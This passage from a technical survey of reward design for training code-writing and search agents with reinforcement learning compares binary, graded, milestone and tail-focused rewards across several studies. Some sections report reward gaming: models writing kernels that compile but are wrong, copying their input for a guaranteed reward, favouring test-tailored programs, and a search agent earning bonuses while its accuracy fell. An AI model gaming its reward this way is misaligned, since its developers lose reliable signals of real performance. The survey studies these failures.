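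The researchers then let the model revise its work. It wrote a kernel, saw the errors or the timing, and tried again, for four turns in all. Sixteen such sequences per task gave 64 kernels, which GRPO compared as one group. Each kernel's reward was its own score plus a discounted share of the scores that followed it:

$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, r_i.$$

Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct and runs at 0.5×, the third reaches 1.5×, and the fourth fails. The scores are 0, 0.8, 1.8 and 0, so the first kernel earns $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.16 \times 1.8 \approx 0.61$ even though it failed. A failed kernel earns 0 only if no later kernel is correct. The extra turns therefore gave failed kernels graded scores, which the single-turn reward did not. This time the average reward rose steadily over 40 steps.

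The researchers tested the models on 100 new tasks and allowed 128 kernels per task, either as separate attempts or as 16 sequences of eight turns. The table shows the average speedup of the best kernel, counting unsolved tasks as 0:

| Model | 128 separate attempts | 16 sequences of 8 turns |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B before training | 0.42× | 0.53× |
| After single-turn training | 0.70× | 0.85× |
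| After multi-turn training | 0.65× | 1.10× |

Feedback at test time helped every model, including the untrained one. Multi-turn training worked better than single-turn training when the model could use feedback, and slightly worse when it could not. With eight turns, both trained models solved 82% of the tasks and beat PyTorch on 43%, so the multi-turn model's higher average came from larger speedups, not from beating PyTorch more often. A few very fast kernels could account for much of the difference in averages.

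All these training runs rewarded speedup, so they do not show how much that part of the reward contributed. A model trained for correctness alone might also have scored higher on speedup, if only because unsolved tasks count as 0 and solving more of them raises the score.

### Credit for kernels that almost work

If learning plateaus because nearly correct kernels score zero, an obvious remedy is to give them partial credit. *Kevin* reports that when kernels earned rewards for compiling or running, the model produced kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

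*AMDKernelVault* describes a more successful attempt. Its reward gives 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct output, and a bonus for a speedup $s$ of at least 1:

$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\; 1.5\right).$$

A 1.1× speedup gets a bonus of only 0.007, a 2× speedup gets 0.375, and any speedup of 4× or more gets 1.5. Small speedups, which may be timing noise, therefore hardly affect the reward, and the cap limits the influence of outliers. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, because training had collapsed with that division.

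The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-8B to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language, for GPUs made by AMD. They tested it on 184 tasks with three rounds of feedback:

| Training | Kernels that compiled | Correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Supervised | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning with three turns | 67.9% | 33.2% |

After reinforcement learning, 49% of the kernels that compiled were also correct, up from 37% before.

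Much of this gain depended on things other than the reward. With single-turn reinforcement learning, accuracy reached only 20.1%, so the extra turns account for 13 of the 23 points that reinforcement learning added. Without the supervised phase, accuracy was 8.5%. The researchers estimate that credit for compiling raised the share of usable training signal from near zero to about 44%, but they give no final accuracy for a model trained without that credit. The supervised phase and the chance to revise may explain why the credit worked better here than in *Kevin*, since both make it easier to turn a kernel that compiles into a correct one.

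### What a speed reward added to earlier training

*CUDA-L1* reports results after each stage of training, which gives a rough idea of what its speed reward contributed. The model first learned from CUDA programs written by other language models, and then from its own correct kernels, regardless of their speed. The next stage used GRPO with the speedup as the reward. In the final version of this stage, the model also saw two earlier kernels and their speedups in its prompt, and had to explain which was better and why before writing a new one.

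| Training | Correct (of 250) | Faster than the reference | Median speedup | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 240 | 50 | 1.00× | 1.14× |
| Then its own correct kernels | 247 | 175 | 1.09× | 1.36× |
| Then GRPO with speedup reward | 247 | 207 | 1.33× | 2.41× |
| The same, with scored examples in the prompt | 249 | 226 | 1.42× | 3.12× |

The number of faster kernels rose most, from 50 to 175, before the trainer rewarded speed. The speedup reward then added 32 more and raised the median speedup from 1.09× to 1.33×, with no loss of correctness. Some of these later gains may reflect the extra training, because the comparison does not include a model trained for the same extra steps on a correctness reward.

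The scored examples helped less, and only when the trainer chose them well. With randomly chosen examples, the median speedup was 1.21×, lower than for GRPO without examples. But examples can help a lot without training. DeepSeek-R1 beat the reference on 18 tasks when asked directly, and on 162 when a search program repeatedly showed it some of the best kernels found so far.

The mean speedups overstate the gain on a typical task. One kernel in the final version ran 120 times as fast as the reference, which alone adds 0.48 to the mean. Dai and colleagues also object that the model trained on the same tasks it was tested on. The results therefore show how far training could speed up these 250 programs, but they are weak evidence about new ones.

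### Milestones against the speedup ratio

Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by creating 6,000 training tasks and removing any that closely resembled KernelBench. They trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters, as an agent that could write, compile, time and revise a kernel over up to 150 turns. They then repeated the training with one component changed or removed at a time. In one run, they replaced their milestone reward of −1, 1, 2 or 3 with the plain speedup over PyTorch's compiler, keeping −1 for incorrect kernels.

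| Version | Correct | Faster than ordinary PyTorch | Faster than the compiler | Speedup over ordinary PyTorch | Speedup over the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60× | 2.11× |
| Speedup as reward | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70× | 1.25× |
| No supervised warm-up | 95.6% | 82.0% | 49.8% | 1.56× | 1.05× |
| No warm-up of the critic | 98.6% | 85.0% | 50.9% | 1.49× | 1.00× |
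| No agent loop | 77.1% | 43.5% | 14.1% | 0.89× | 0.69× |

The two rewards gave similar correctness, but the model trained with the milestone reward wrote kernels faster than the compiler's on far more tasks. Its kernels were also much faster on average, which is surprising because the milestone reward stops rising once a kernel takes 5% less time than the compiler's version. Perhaps the techniques that make a kernel faster than the compiler's on hard tasks often bring much larger gains on other tasks.

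Outliers may explain why the plain speedup was a weak reward. Suppose the model improves a kernel from 0.95× to 1.06× of the compiler's speed on a hard task, and from 5× to 20× on an easy one. The speedup reward rises by 0.11 on the hard task and by 15 on the easy one, so the easy task can have over a hundred times as much influence on training. With milestones, the reward rises by 1 on the hard task (if both versions of the kernel are faster than ordinary PyTorch) and does not change on the easy one.

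Timing noise makes this imbalance worse, because errors in the ratio grow with the speedup. A 2% timing error changes the reward of a 20× kernel by about 0.4, nearly four times the reward for the real improvement on the hard task. With milestone rewards, the same error matters only if the kernel's speedup is close to a threshold.

Dai and colleagues used PPO, which does not rescale the rewards for each task. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which would remove much of the imbalance between tasks. The plain speedup might therefore do less badly with GRPO, although an outlier could still dominate its own group. A reward can also limit outliers without milestones. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* takes the logarithm of the speedup, capped at 16×, and subtracts a penalty if a kernel's timings vary a lot.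 Dai and colleagues compared only milestones and the plain ratio, so their result does not show whether milestones would beat a capped or logarithmic reward, or whether noise or outliers did more harm.

The other rows show that the milestone reward depended on the rest of the system. Without either warm-up phase, training became unstable and eventually collapsed, so the table gives results from the last test before the collapse. A model trained to write each kernel in a single attempt, without feedback, ended with the same 0.69× speedup over the compiler as the untrained Seed1.6.

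### A single threshold against finer scores

Chambon and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of binary and graded rewards for speed. Their models wrote each contest program in one attempt and saw no timings, so feedback and extra turns could not account for differences between rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 10,000 steps and measured how many of its programs were correct, and how many were also as fast as the fastest half or the fastest 30% of human solutions:

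| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest half | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Running time, if correct | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Rank among human solutions, if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Binary: correct and in fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

The last three rewards also used improved tests. The improved tests alone raised the share of programs in the fastest half by 2.6 points. The binary speed reward added another 10.7 points with little change in correctness. The reward based on raw running time added only 1.1 points and lowered correctness by 3.8 points. Repeated runs suggest that differences of more than about 2 points are unlikely to be chance, so the running-time reward's loss of correctness is more certain than its gain in speed.

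Rewarding incorrect programs for speed gave worse results. When the researchers added a speed score to a correctness score, only 35.8% of programs were correct under the binary version, and none were correct when they rewarded speed alone.

Training with the binary reward produced better results than training with the continuous rank, even at a stricter standard than the binary reward used. It put 6.0% of programs in the fastest 10%, compared with 4.2% for the continuous rank. The earlier result for boxes drawn around objects was the opposite, with the full score doing better above the binary threshold. Chambon and colleagues suggest that coarse rewards filter out timing noise.

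The relative weight of speed and correctness may matter more. Under the continuous reward, a wrong program scores −1 and a correct one scores between 0 and 1 according to its rank. Turning a wrong program into a correct one at the 40th percentile raises the reward by 1.6, but moving it from the 40th to the 20th percentile adds only 0.2. The binary reward goes only to programs that are both correct and fast. When the researchers compressed the scores for correct programs to two thirds and then half of their original range, the share in the fastest half fell from 24.3% to 21.9% and then 21.4%. Noise among correct programs does not explain this decline well, because compressing the range shrinks the noise as much as the real differences. Repeated timings also moved a program's rank by only about 3 percentage points.

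The binary speed reward performed best, even though it often gave every attempt in a group the same score. Early in training, this happened in about 40–50% of groups under rewards of this kind. Over a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the trainer skipped about 32% of batches for this reason, compared with 25% when it rewarded correctness on the original tests. With CWM, a stronger 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, the speed reward reduced the number of skipped batches by 10%. CWM often solved a problem on every attempt, and the speed reward separated those correct programs into fast and slow ones. A stricter binary reward can therefore restore updates on tasks the model has already mastered.

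Chambon and colleagues also had to adapt GRPO to noisy timings. They sampled more programs per problem and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so that a single timing fluctuation could not produce a large advantage. They discarded programs more than 30 training steps old because the speed of the test machines drifted. Larger training batches had the biggest reported effect, raising the share of programs in the fastest 30% by up to 60%. A reward that seems to fail may therefore work if the updates are less noisy.

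The binary reward's advantage was less clear in larger models. For CWM, it put 50.4% of programs in the fastest half, compared with 35.6% for correctness training on the same improved tests, while correctness fell slightly from 71.5% to 70.2%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share in the fastest half rose from 28.7% to 39.6%, but correctness fell from 60.0% to 55.7%. A stepped reward that also gave credit for slow correct programs kept correctness at 59.6% and put 36.3% of programs in the fastest half.

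## Why can training on a graded reward still settle for a mediocre result?

A graded reward separates better answers from worse ones, but GRPO and RLOO use it to raise the average score. A model can often do that fastest by giving a safe, moderate answer every time. Once it does, all the answers in a group get the same score and the updates stop, as they would with a binary reward.

### A model that learned to copy

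This happened in an experiment from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B slow but correct C++ programs from programming contests and asked it for faster versions. A rewritten program earned 0 if it failed any test; otherwise, its reward was its speedup over the original. They measured running time in a simulator that always gives the same program the same time, so copying the original earned exactly 1.

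Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. The researchers then trained the model with groups of 16, using GRPO, RLOO or their own method, TailRL. With GRPO and RLOO, the model soon learned to copy the input. Over 98% of its programs were correct, but the mean reward settled just below 1. TailRL reached a mean reward of 2.92, although fewer of its programs were correct.

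On 878 new problems with 1,024 attempts each, the best program was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original after TailRL, 0.98 times after GRPO and 0.96 times after RLOO. The untrained model's best programs were nearly twice as fast as the original, so training with GRPO and RLOO made the best of many attempts worse. In one of these problems, the program computes the edit distance between two words. The best of 64 attempts after GRPO or RLOO was an exact copy of the original program, while TailRL's best ran 27 times as fast. TailRL's program used the same algorithm but no longer cleared a table of a million numbers before starting.

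TailRL's mean reward was nearly three times what copying earns, so GRPO and RLOO fell far short of the highest average reward they could have reached. They ended up copying because training got stuck before reaching a better strategy, not because copying had a higher average reward than fast rewriting.

### Why the likelier answer wins

In the earlier policy with a separate parameter for each answer, each parameter grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. An excellent answer has a large advantage, but if the model rarely gives it, the product can still be small.

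If we treat the three outcomes in the C++ experiment as three single answers and assume that the faster programs average 3×, the expected reward $V$ is about 0.30. The parameter for copying then grows at a rate of $0.235 \times 0.70 \approx 0.165$, almost three times the rate for the fast program, which is $0.021 \times 2.70 \approx 0.057$. The real gap may be wider, because the 2.1% is split among many different faster programs.

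Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay near a likely answer with a mediocre reward for an arbitrarily long time, even with exact gradients. Their proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt. It implies that scoring the mediocre answer lower than it deserves can work better than scoring it accurately, because the policy moves toward that answer less and may reach the best one sooner. For the C++ task, this suggests giving no reward to a program that is no faster than the original. It may also help explain why Chambon and colleagues got faster programs from a binary reward that treated slow, correct programs as failures than from a finer score.

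Sampling makes the problem worse. If each sampled program has a 2.1% chance of being correct and faster, 71% of groups of 16 contain no such program, and in those groups a copy is the best answer available. As the model copies more often, the alternatives become even rarer. In the GRPO and RLOO runs, the policy's entropy fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Maximising the logarithm of success

TailRL extends MaxRL, a method for binary rewards that Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). MaxRL maximises the logarithm of the success probability, $\log p$, instead of $p$ itself. Reinforce-Ada is also designed to maximise $\log p$, but it samples more answers to hard prompts, whereas MaxRL only changes how the trainer weights the answers it already has.

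The logarithm has a series expansion in powers of the failure probability:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ answers are all wrong. One minus this is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Differentiating the series therefore gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{Pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the gradient of succeeding in a single attempt. The later terms matter most when success is rare.

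To estimate this gradient, MaxRL averages the score functions of the correct answers alone. If $K$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, it divides their sum by $K$, where REINFORCE divides by $G$. The mean score function of a correct answer is $\nabla p/p$, and a group contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, so the expected update is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}\,\nabla p = \sum_{k=1}^{G} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{Pass@}k.$$

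A group of $G$ rollouts thus yields exactly the first $G$ terms of the series. At $p = 0.05$, the full series would multiply $\nabla p$ by 20, while a group of 16 multiplies it by 11. Larger groups bring MaxRL closer to maximising $\log p$, but in RLOO they only reduce the noise.

In practice, the trainer also subtracts a baseline, which makes the advantage $(r - \text{mean})/\text{mean}$. In a group of eight with one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of +7 and the others get −1. With four correct answers, each correct answer gets +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. A group with no correct answers still gives no update.

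Tajwar and colleagues report that, on mathematics problems, sampling at test time was up to 20 times as efficient after training with MaxRL as after training with GRPO, when a perfect checker picked out the correct answer. Others have since changed the weights $1/k$. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, generalises them while keeping the exact match between the objective and its estimate from a finite group. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) gives equal weight to several powers of the failure probability.

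For any one prompt, MaxRL's average update is still in the direction $\nabla p$, as with every method that uses only binary rewards. With a graded reward, the same idea can also change the direction of the update.

### Rewarding every level of performance

A graded reward contains a pass/fail test at every possible threshold. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a rollout scores above $\tau$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The average reward is the area under this curve, and TailRL takes the logarithm before adding up:

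$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

A policy that always copies its input has zero probability of exceeding a speedup of 1. This lowers its average reward somewhat, but the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, so under TailRL's full objective the policy is the worst possible whenever faster programs exist. The gradient multiplies each $\nabla p(\tau)$ by $1/p(\tau)$, so levels the policy rarely reaches get the most weight.

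TailRL's gradient is also a weighted sum of the gradients of Best-of-k, the expected highest reward among $k$ rollouts:

$$\nabla J_{\text{TailRL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{Best-of-}k.$$

Policies with the same average reward can have very different best-of-k rewards. In the earlier example, the safe 1.2× program and the risky 3.0× program that works 40% of the time both average 1.2×. With eight attempts, the expected best is still 1.2× for the safe program but 2.95× for the risky one.

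To compute the weights for a group, the trainer divides each slice of reward equally among the rollouts that score above it. With the rewards sorted from lowest to highest and $r_{(0)} = \omega_{(0)} = 0$, the weights follow

$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{r_{(i)} - r_{(i-1)}}{G - i + 1}.$$

Take the eight correct programs from the earlier example. All eight share the first 1.0 of speedup, so each gets 0.125. Six programs share the slice from 1.0 to 1.1, which adds 0.017 to each. The last slice, from 1.9 to 3.0, goes entirely to the fastest program. Subtracting the mean weight of 0.375 gives TailRL's advantages. (The rewards can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, because rescaling them changes only the size of the update.)

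| Speedup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.47 | −0.32 | 0 | +0.63 | +2.37 |
| TailRL | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.12 | +0.08 | +1.18 |

The 3.0× program gets 15 times the advantage of the 1.9× program under TailRL, compared with just under 4 times under GRPO.

The difference is larger in a group like those from the start of the C++ experiment. Suppose 12 programs are wrong, three are copies and one runs at 3×. Under GRPO or RLOO, the three copies together get 71% as much positive weight as the fast program. Under TailRL they get 9%, because all four correct programs share the credit for reaching 1×, while the fast program alone gets the credit for speed above 1×.

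This concentration is harmful when scores are unreliable, because a false speedup at the top of a group would dominate the update even more than under GRPO. The simulator prevented this in the C++ experiment, but ordinary timings on a busy machine would not.

TailRL does not always improve the success rate with one attempt. When the researchers also trained two models to look at a screenshot and choose where to click, TailRL and RLOO did about equally well with one attempt. But after TailRL, the 3-billion-parameter model needed only 8 attempts to match its success rate with 1,024 attempts after RLOO, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed only 4. These results come from one run per method.

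### When the best answers are rare from the start

A maze experiment in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the starting policy matters. A small network (3 million parameters) took a maze as text and output a path. A path that hit a wall earned 0. Any other path earned up to 0.5 based on how close it ended to the goal, and paths that reached the goal earned up to 0.5 more, with shorter paths earning more. Only a shortest path earned the full reward of 1.

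The researchers stopped supervised training at seven points, which gave them starting policies that found a shortest path in 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts. They trained each policy for 5,000 steps with 16 rollouts per maze. From the better starting points, GRPO, RLOO and TailRL all learned well. From the worst ones, TailRL still learned to solve mazes, but GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably even though their reward gave partial credit for progress.

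Sampling more rollouts did not help GRPO or RLOO. The researchers took a policy with a 0.024% success rate and varied the number of rollouts per maze from 4 to 256. GRPO stayed close to its starting level throughout, and RLOO never found shortest paths. TailRL also failed with 4 rollouts, but it improved sharply with 16. With 256 rollouts for each of 256 mazes, the starting policy would produce about 16 shortest paths per step, so GRPO had good examples to learn from but gave them too little weight.

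Under GRPO and RLOO, the policy lost most of its randomness within a few hundred steps, and its paths stayed about the same length. Under TailRL, the paths grew steadily longer. The two standard methods may have stopped exploring because a short path that stops before hitting a wall earns partial credit, while a longer one risks earning nothing.

The researchers also tested PKPO, a method that maximises Best-of-k for one chosen $k$. PKPO improved the policy from every starting point, but the resulting policies solved fewer mazes in a single attempt than those trained with TailRL.

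### Training for one best solution

For some problems, the average does not matter. An engineer who wants the fastest kernel needs one excellent program and can discard the rest. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) designed TTT-Discover for such cases. It trains a model on the same problem the model has to solve. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps with 512 rollouts per step, at a cost of about $500 per problem.

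TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with an "entropic" objective:

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]} - 1.$$

For small $\beta$, maximising this objective is nearly the same as maximising the average reward. As $\beta$ grows, the highest reward dominates. With $\beta = 1.5$, the eight speedups from the earlier example give an advantage of +4.00 to the 3.0× program, −0.04 to the 1.9× program and −0.75 to the slowest two.

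If $\beta$ is fixed, a large value makes the early steps of training unstable, while a small one makes the advantages vanish later, when even good improvements change the reward only slightly. For example, going from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds may take a breakthrough, but it raises a reward equal to the inverse of the running time by only about 5%. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each group to control how strongly the weights favour the best rollouts.

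The other component is reuse. TTT-Discover keeps earlier solutions in an archive and asks the model to improve one of them instead of starting from nothing. It picks the solution $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from $s$ has reached, whereas similar formulas usually use the average. The term $P(s)$ depends on the rank of $s$ in the archive, $n(s)$ is the number of times the search has expanded $s$ or its descendants, and $T$ is the total number of expansions. The constant $c$ sets the balance between expanding promising solutions and neglected ones.

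TTT-Discover produced several results that were the best known at the time:

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 samples, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
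| TriMul kernel on an H100 GPU, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The goal in the first three problems is to find a function that proves the tightest possible mathematical bound. TriMul is an operation used in predicting protein structures. TTT-Discover did not beat the earlier AI record on the second autocorrelation inequality, and in another kernel competition its programs were no better than the best human entry. On Erdős's problem, sampling 25,600 answers without training also broke the earlier record, so training accounts for only part of the improvement there. On TriMul, sampling alone fell far short of the best human kernel.

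Yuksekgonul and colleagues then changed one or both components on the TriMul task, with the same number of samples each time:

| Training objective | Starting point for each attempt | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | Archive, chosen by the formula | 1,203 |
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | Archive, simpler rule | 1,329 |
| Entropic, fixed $\beta$ | Archive, chosen by the formula | 1,484 |
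| Average reward | Archive, chosen by the formula | 1,986 |
| No training | Archive, chosen by the formula | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Reuse made the biggest difference, since neither objective improved much on plain sampling without it. With reuse, training on the average reward was only 4% better than no training, while the entropic objective cut the running time by 42%. A good starting point probably makes improvements common enough for the objective to reinforce them. The table reports the best kernel from each run on one task, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. The researchers also note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

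### Directions that do not pay off yet

The entropic objective gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so it makes the model less likely to write a slow program even when that program contains the beginnings of a better algorithm. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, worry that this training abandons such directions before anyone can tell how useful they are.

Feng and colleagues add a bonus for surprise. A small network learns to predict how each token will change the language model's internal state, and the size of its error determines the bonus. The bonus applies only when the model chooses a token other than its most likely one, and its weight shrinks during training. They compared this method with TTT-Discover on three Qwen3 models, keeping everything else the same.

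The largest gain came on a task about Hadamard matrices, which are grids of +1 and −1 whose rows are all perpendicular. The bonus raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score from 0.785 to 0.928, but raised the 8-billion-parameter model's only from 0.581 to 0.605 and the 14-billion-parameter model's only from 0.586 to 0.606. On Erdős's problem, the largest model's bound improved from 0.380918 to 0.380880, and on a circle-packing task the two methods tied.

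The figures are averages of three runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied, so some of the small gains may be due to chance. The researchers chose the strength of the bonus for most tasks by trying several values on those same tasks. On some tasks, the largest value gave worse results than no bonus.

It is also unclear whether the bonus worked by preserving different ideas. Programs were more varied with the bonus, but the measure of variety compared only their length, number of lines and set of characters. Two programs can differ in all three and still use the same algorithm. The bonus also cannot restart learning in a group whose answers all score the same, because CURIO discards those groups before computing the update.

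## When do graded rewards lead the model away from the goal?

A graded reward can mislead training if the score is a poor proxy, one that rises without the model getting closer to what the trainer wants. The best-studied example is partial credit for passing unit tests. A sound score can also mislead training if comparing scores within a group produces misleading advantages. In the most extreme case, a small bonus for accurate predictions drove the success rate of AI agents to zero.

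### Partial credit for passing tests

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, rewarding the share of unit tests passed (the pass rate) sped up early learning but did not raise final performance. The researchers investigated why.

The experiments used three models, trained on 3,521 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. To isolate the effect of the reward, all runs used one gradient step per batch, no KL penalty and otherwise identical settings. The test set had 403 newer problems.

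| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With one attempt per problem, the two rewards performed equally well except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward was 2.2 points ahead. With 16 attempts, the binary reward led by seven to nine problems in all four comparisons. In the first comparison, the model solved 15 test problems only after binary training and 8 only after pass-rate training, a split that chance could easily produce. The study also does not report how much results vary between repeated runs. It is therefore good evidence that partial credit did not help,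 but only weak evidence of harm.

The early speed-up was clear in the first GRPO run and much smaller with RLOO. The researchers suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences between partly correct programs while fully correct ones are still rare. By the end, the two versions of the first model, one trained with each reward, agreed on 97% of the training problems, counting a problem as solved if any sampled program passed every test.

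A lack of distinct scores does not explain the result. Among the groups whose scores varied, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs in them earned partial credit.

### Which programs partial credit reinforces

The researchers next checked whether partial credit pushes the model towards correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with the pass-rate reward and looked at groups without a fully correct program. Partial credit should help most in these groups, because a binary reward gives no update there. For 392 such problems, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct solution $y^*$. The researchers then applied a small GRPO update from the group and measured the change in the solution's log-probability,

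$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the parameters after the update.

The changes clustered near zero. The correct solution's probability clearly rose when the researchers added a rewritten version of it to each group, as expected, because the update then promotes a near copy. The near-zero changes suggest that partial credit restored updates in these groups without giving them a useful direction, although an update could have favoured another correct program that the test did not measure.

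The researchers repeated the test with one program at a time. Updates on some programs raised the probability of the correct solution, updates on others lowered it, and the effects largely cancelled. Some cancellation would occur even with a perfect score, because making a wrong program less likely also makes similar programs less likely, including correct ones. It matters more whether partial credit reinforces the wrong programs.

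DeepSeek-R1 compared each failed program with the correct solution. The researchers counted a program as helpful if it was close to the solution and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was tailored to the tests or was too slow. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), a harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

In one such task, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each in turn. On large grids the product became so big that the program ran out of time, but it still passed 84% of the tests. Another attempt followed the right approach but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The update made the slow attempt more likely and the one with the right approach less likely.

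The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 found this conflict in 23.0% of groups, and the rate ranged from 21.5% to 57.4% across eight combinations of judge and instructions. A second measure varied less. In 29% to 37% of groups with both kinds of failure, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In the rest, the helpful program did at least as well, so the pass rate is informative but unreliable.

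Partial credit may do more damage in groups that already contain a correct program, though the researchers did not test this. Suppose one of 16 programs passes every test, eight pass 90% and seven pass none. The mean reward is 0.51, so the correct program has an advantage of 0.49 and each of the eight has 0.39, before any scaling. Together, the eight flawed programs get more than six times as much positive weight as the correct one. A binary reward would give all of the positive weight to the correct program.

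The researchers also tried two variants on the first model. Using the pass rate for 256 steps and then the binary reward gave a Pass@1 of 40.6% and a Pass@16 of 57.8%, practically the same as using the binary reward throughout. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave 40.4% and 55.3%. This second variant only approximates the method Xiaomi used for its MiMo model, because the details of that method are not public. The researchers did not tune the settings separately for each reward. All the tasks were Python problems of the kind used in programming contests.

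The four-level reward for offshore-engineering programs, described earlier, did raise the final level. Its levels were stages that every correct program must go through, since a program that does not run cannot pass the engineering checks. By contrast, a program can pass more tests with a method that will never pass them all.

### A search agent that searched too much

A score for the final answer can also leave out how the model reaches it. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. With a reward for exactly matching the correct answer, accuracy levelled off around step 2,000, below that of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. Verma then switched to F1, which here measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. The switch, combined with dynamic sampling and the changes from Dr. GRPO, raised the plateau somewhat.

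The agent still often answered from memory or ignored what its searches had found. When F1 was the only reward, it made many redundant searches without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Verma stopped the run around step 600. F1 did not penalize extra searches, and they occasionally helped. The exact-match reward would not penalize them either, so grading the answer more finely does not fix the problem.

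Verma next set the reward to F1 plus a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent could raise its reward by earning the bonus and avoiding penalties without answering correctly. In a group where every answer has an F1 of 0, only differences in the bonus and penalties determine the advantages. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs that ran into the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

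The remedy was to make the behaviour terms count only when the answer is at least partly right. With $F$ for the F1 score and $B$ for the sum of the other four terms, the new reward is

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

The factor $F\,\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F = 0.5$ and 0.73 at $F = 1$. A completely wrong answer therefore no longer gets points for good behaviour, but it also gets no penalty for excessive searching. If every answer in a group is completely wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the group gives no update. Verma warns that this can bring back the original lack of signal on hard tasks.

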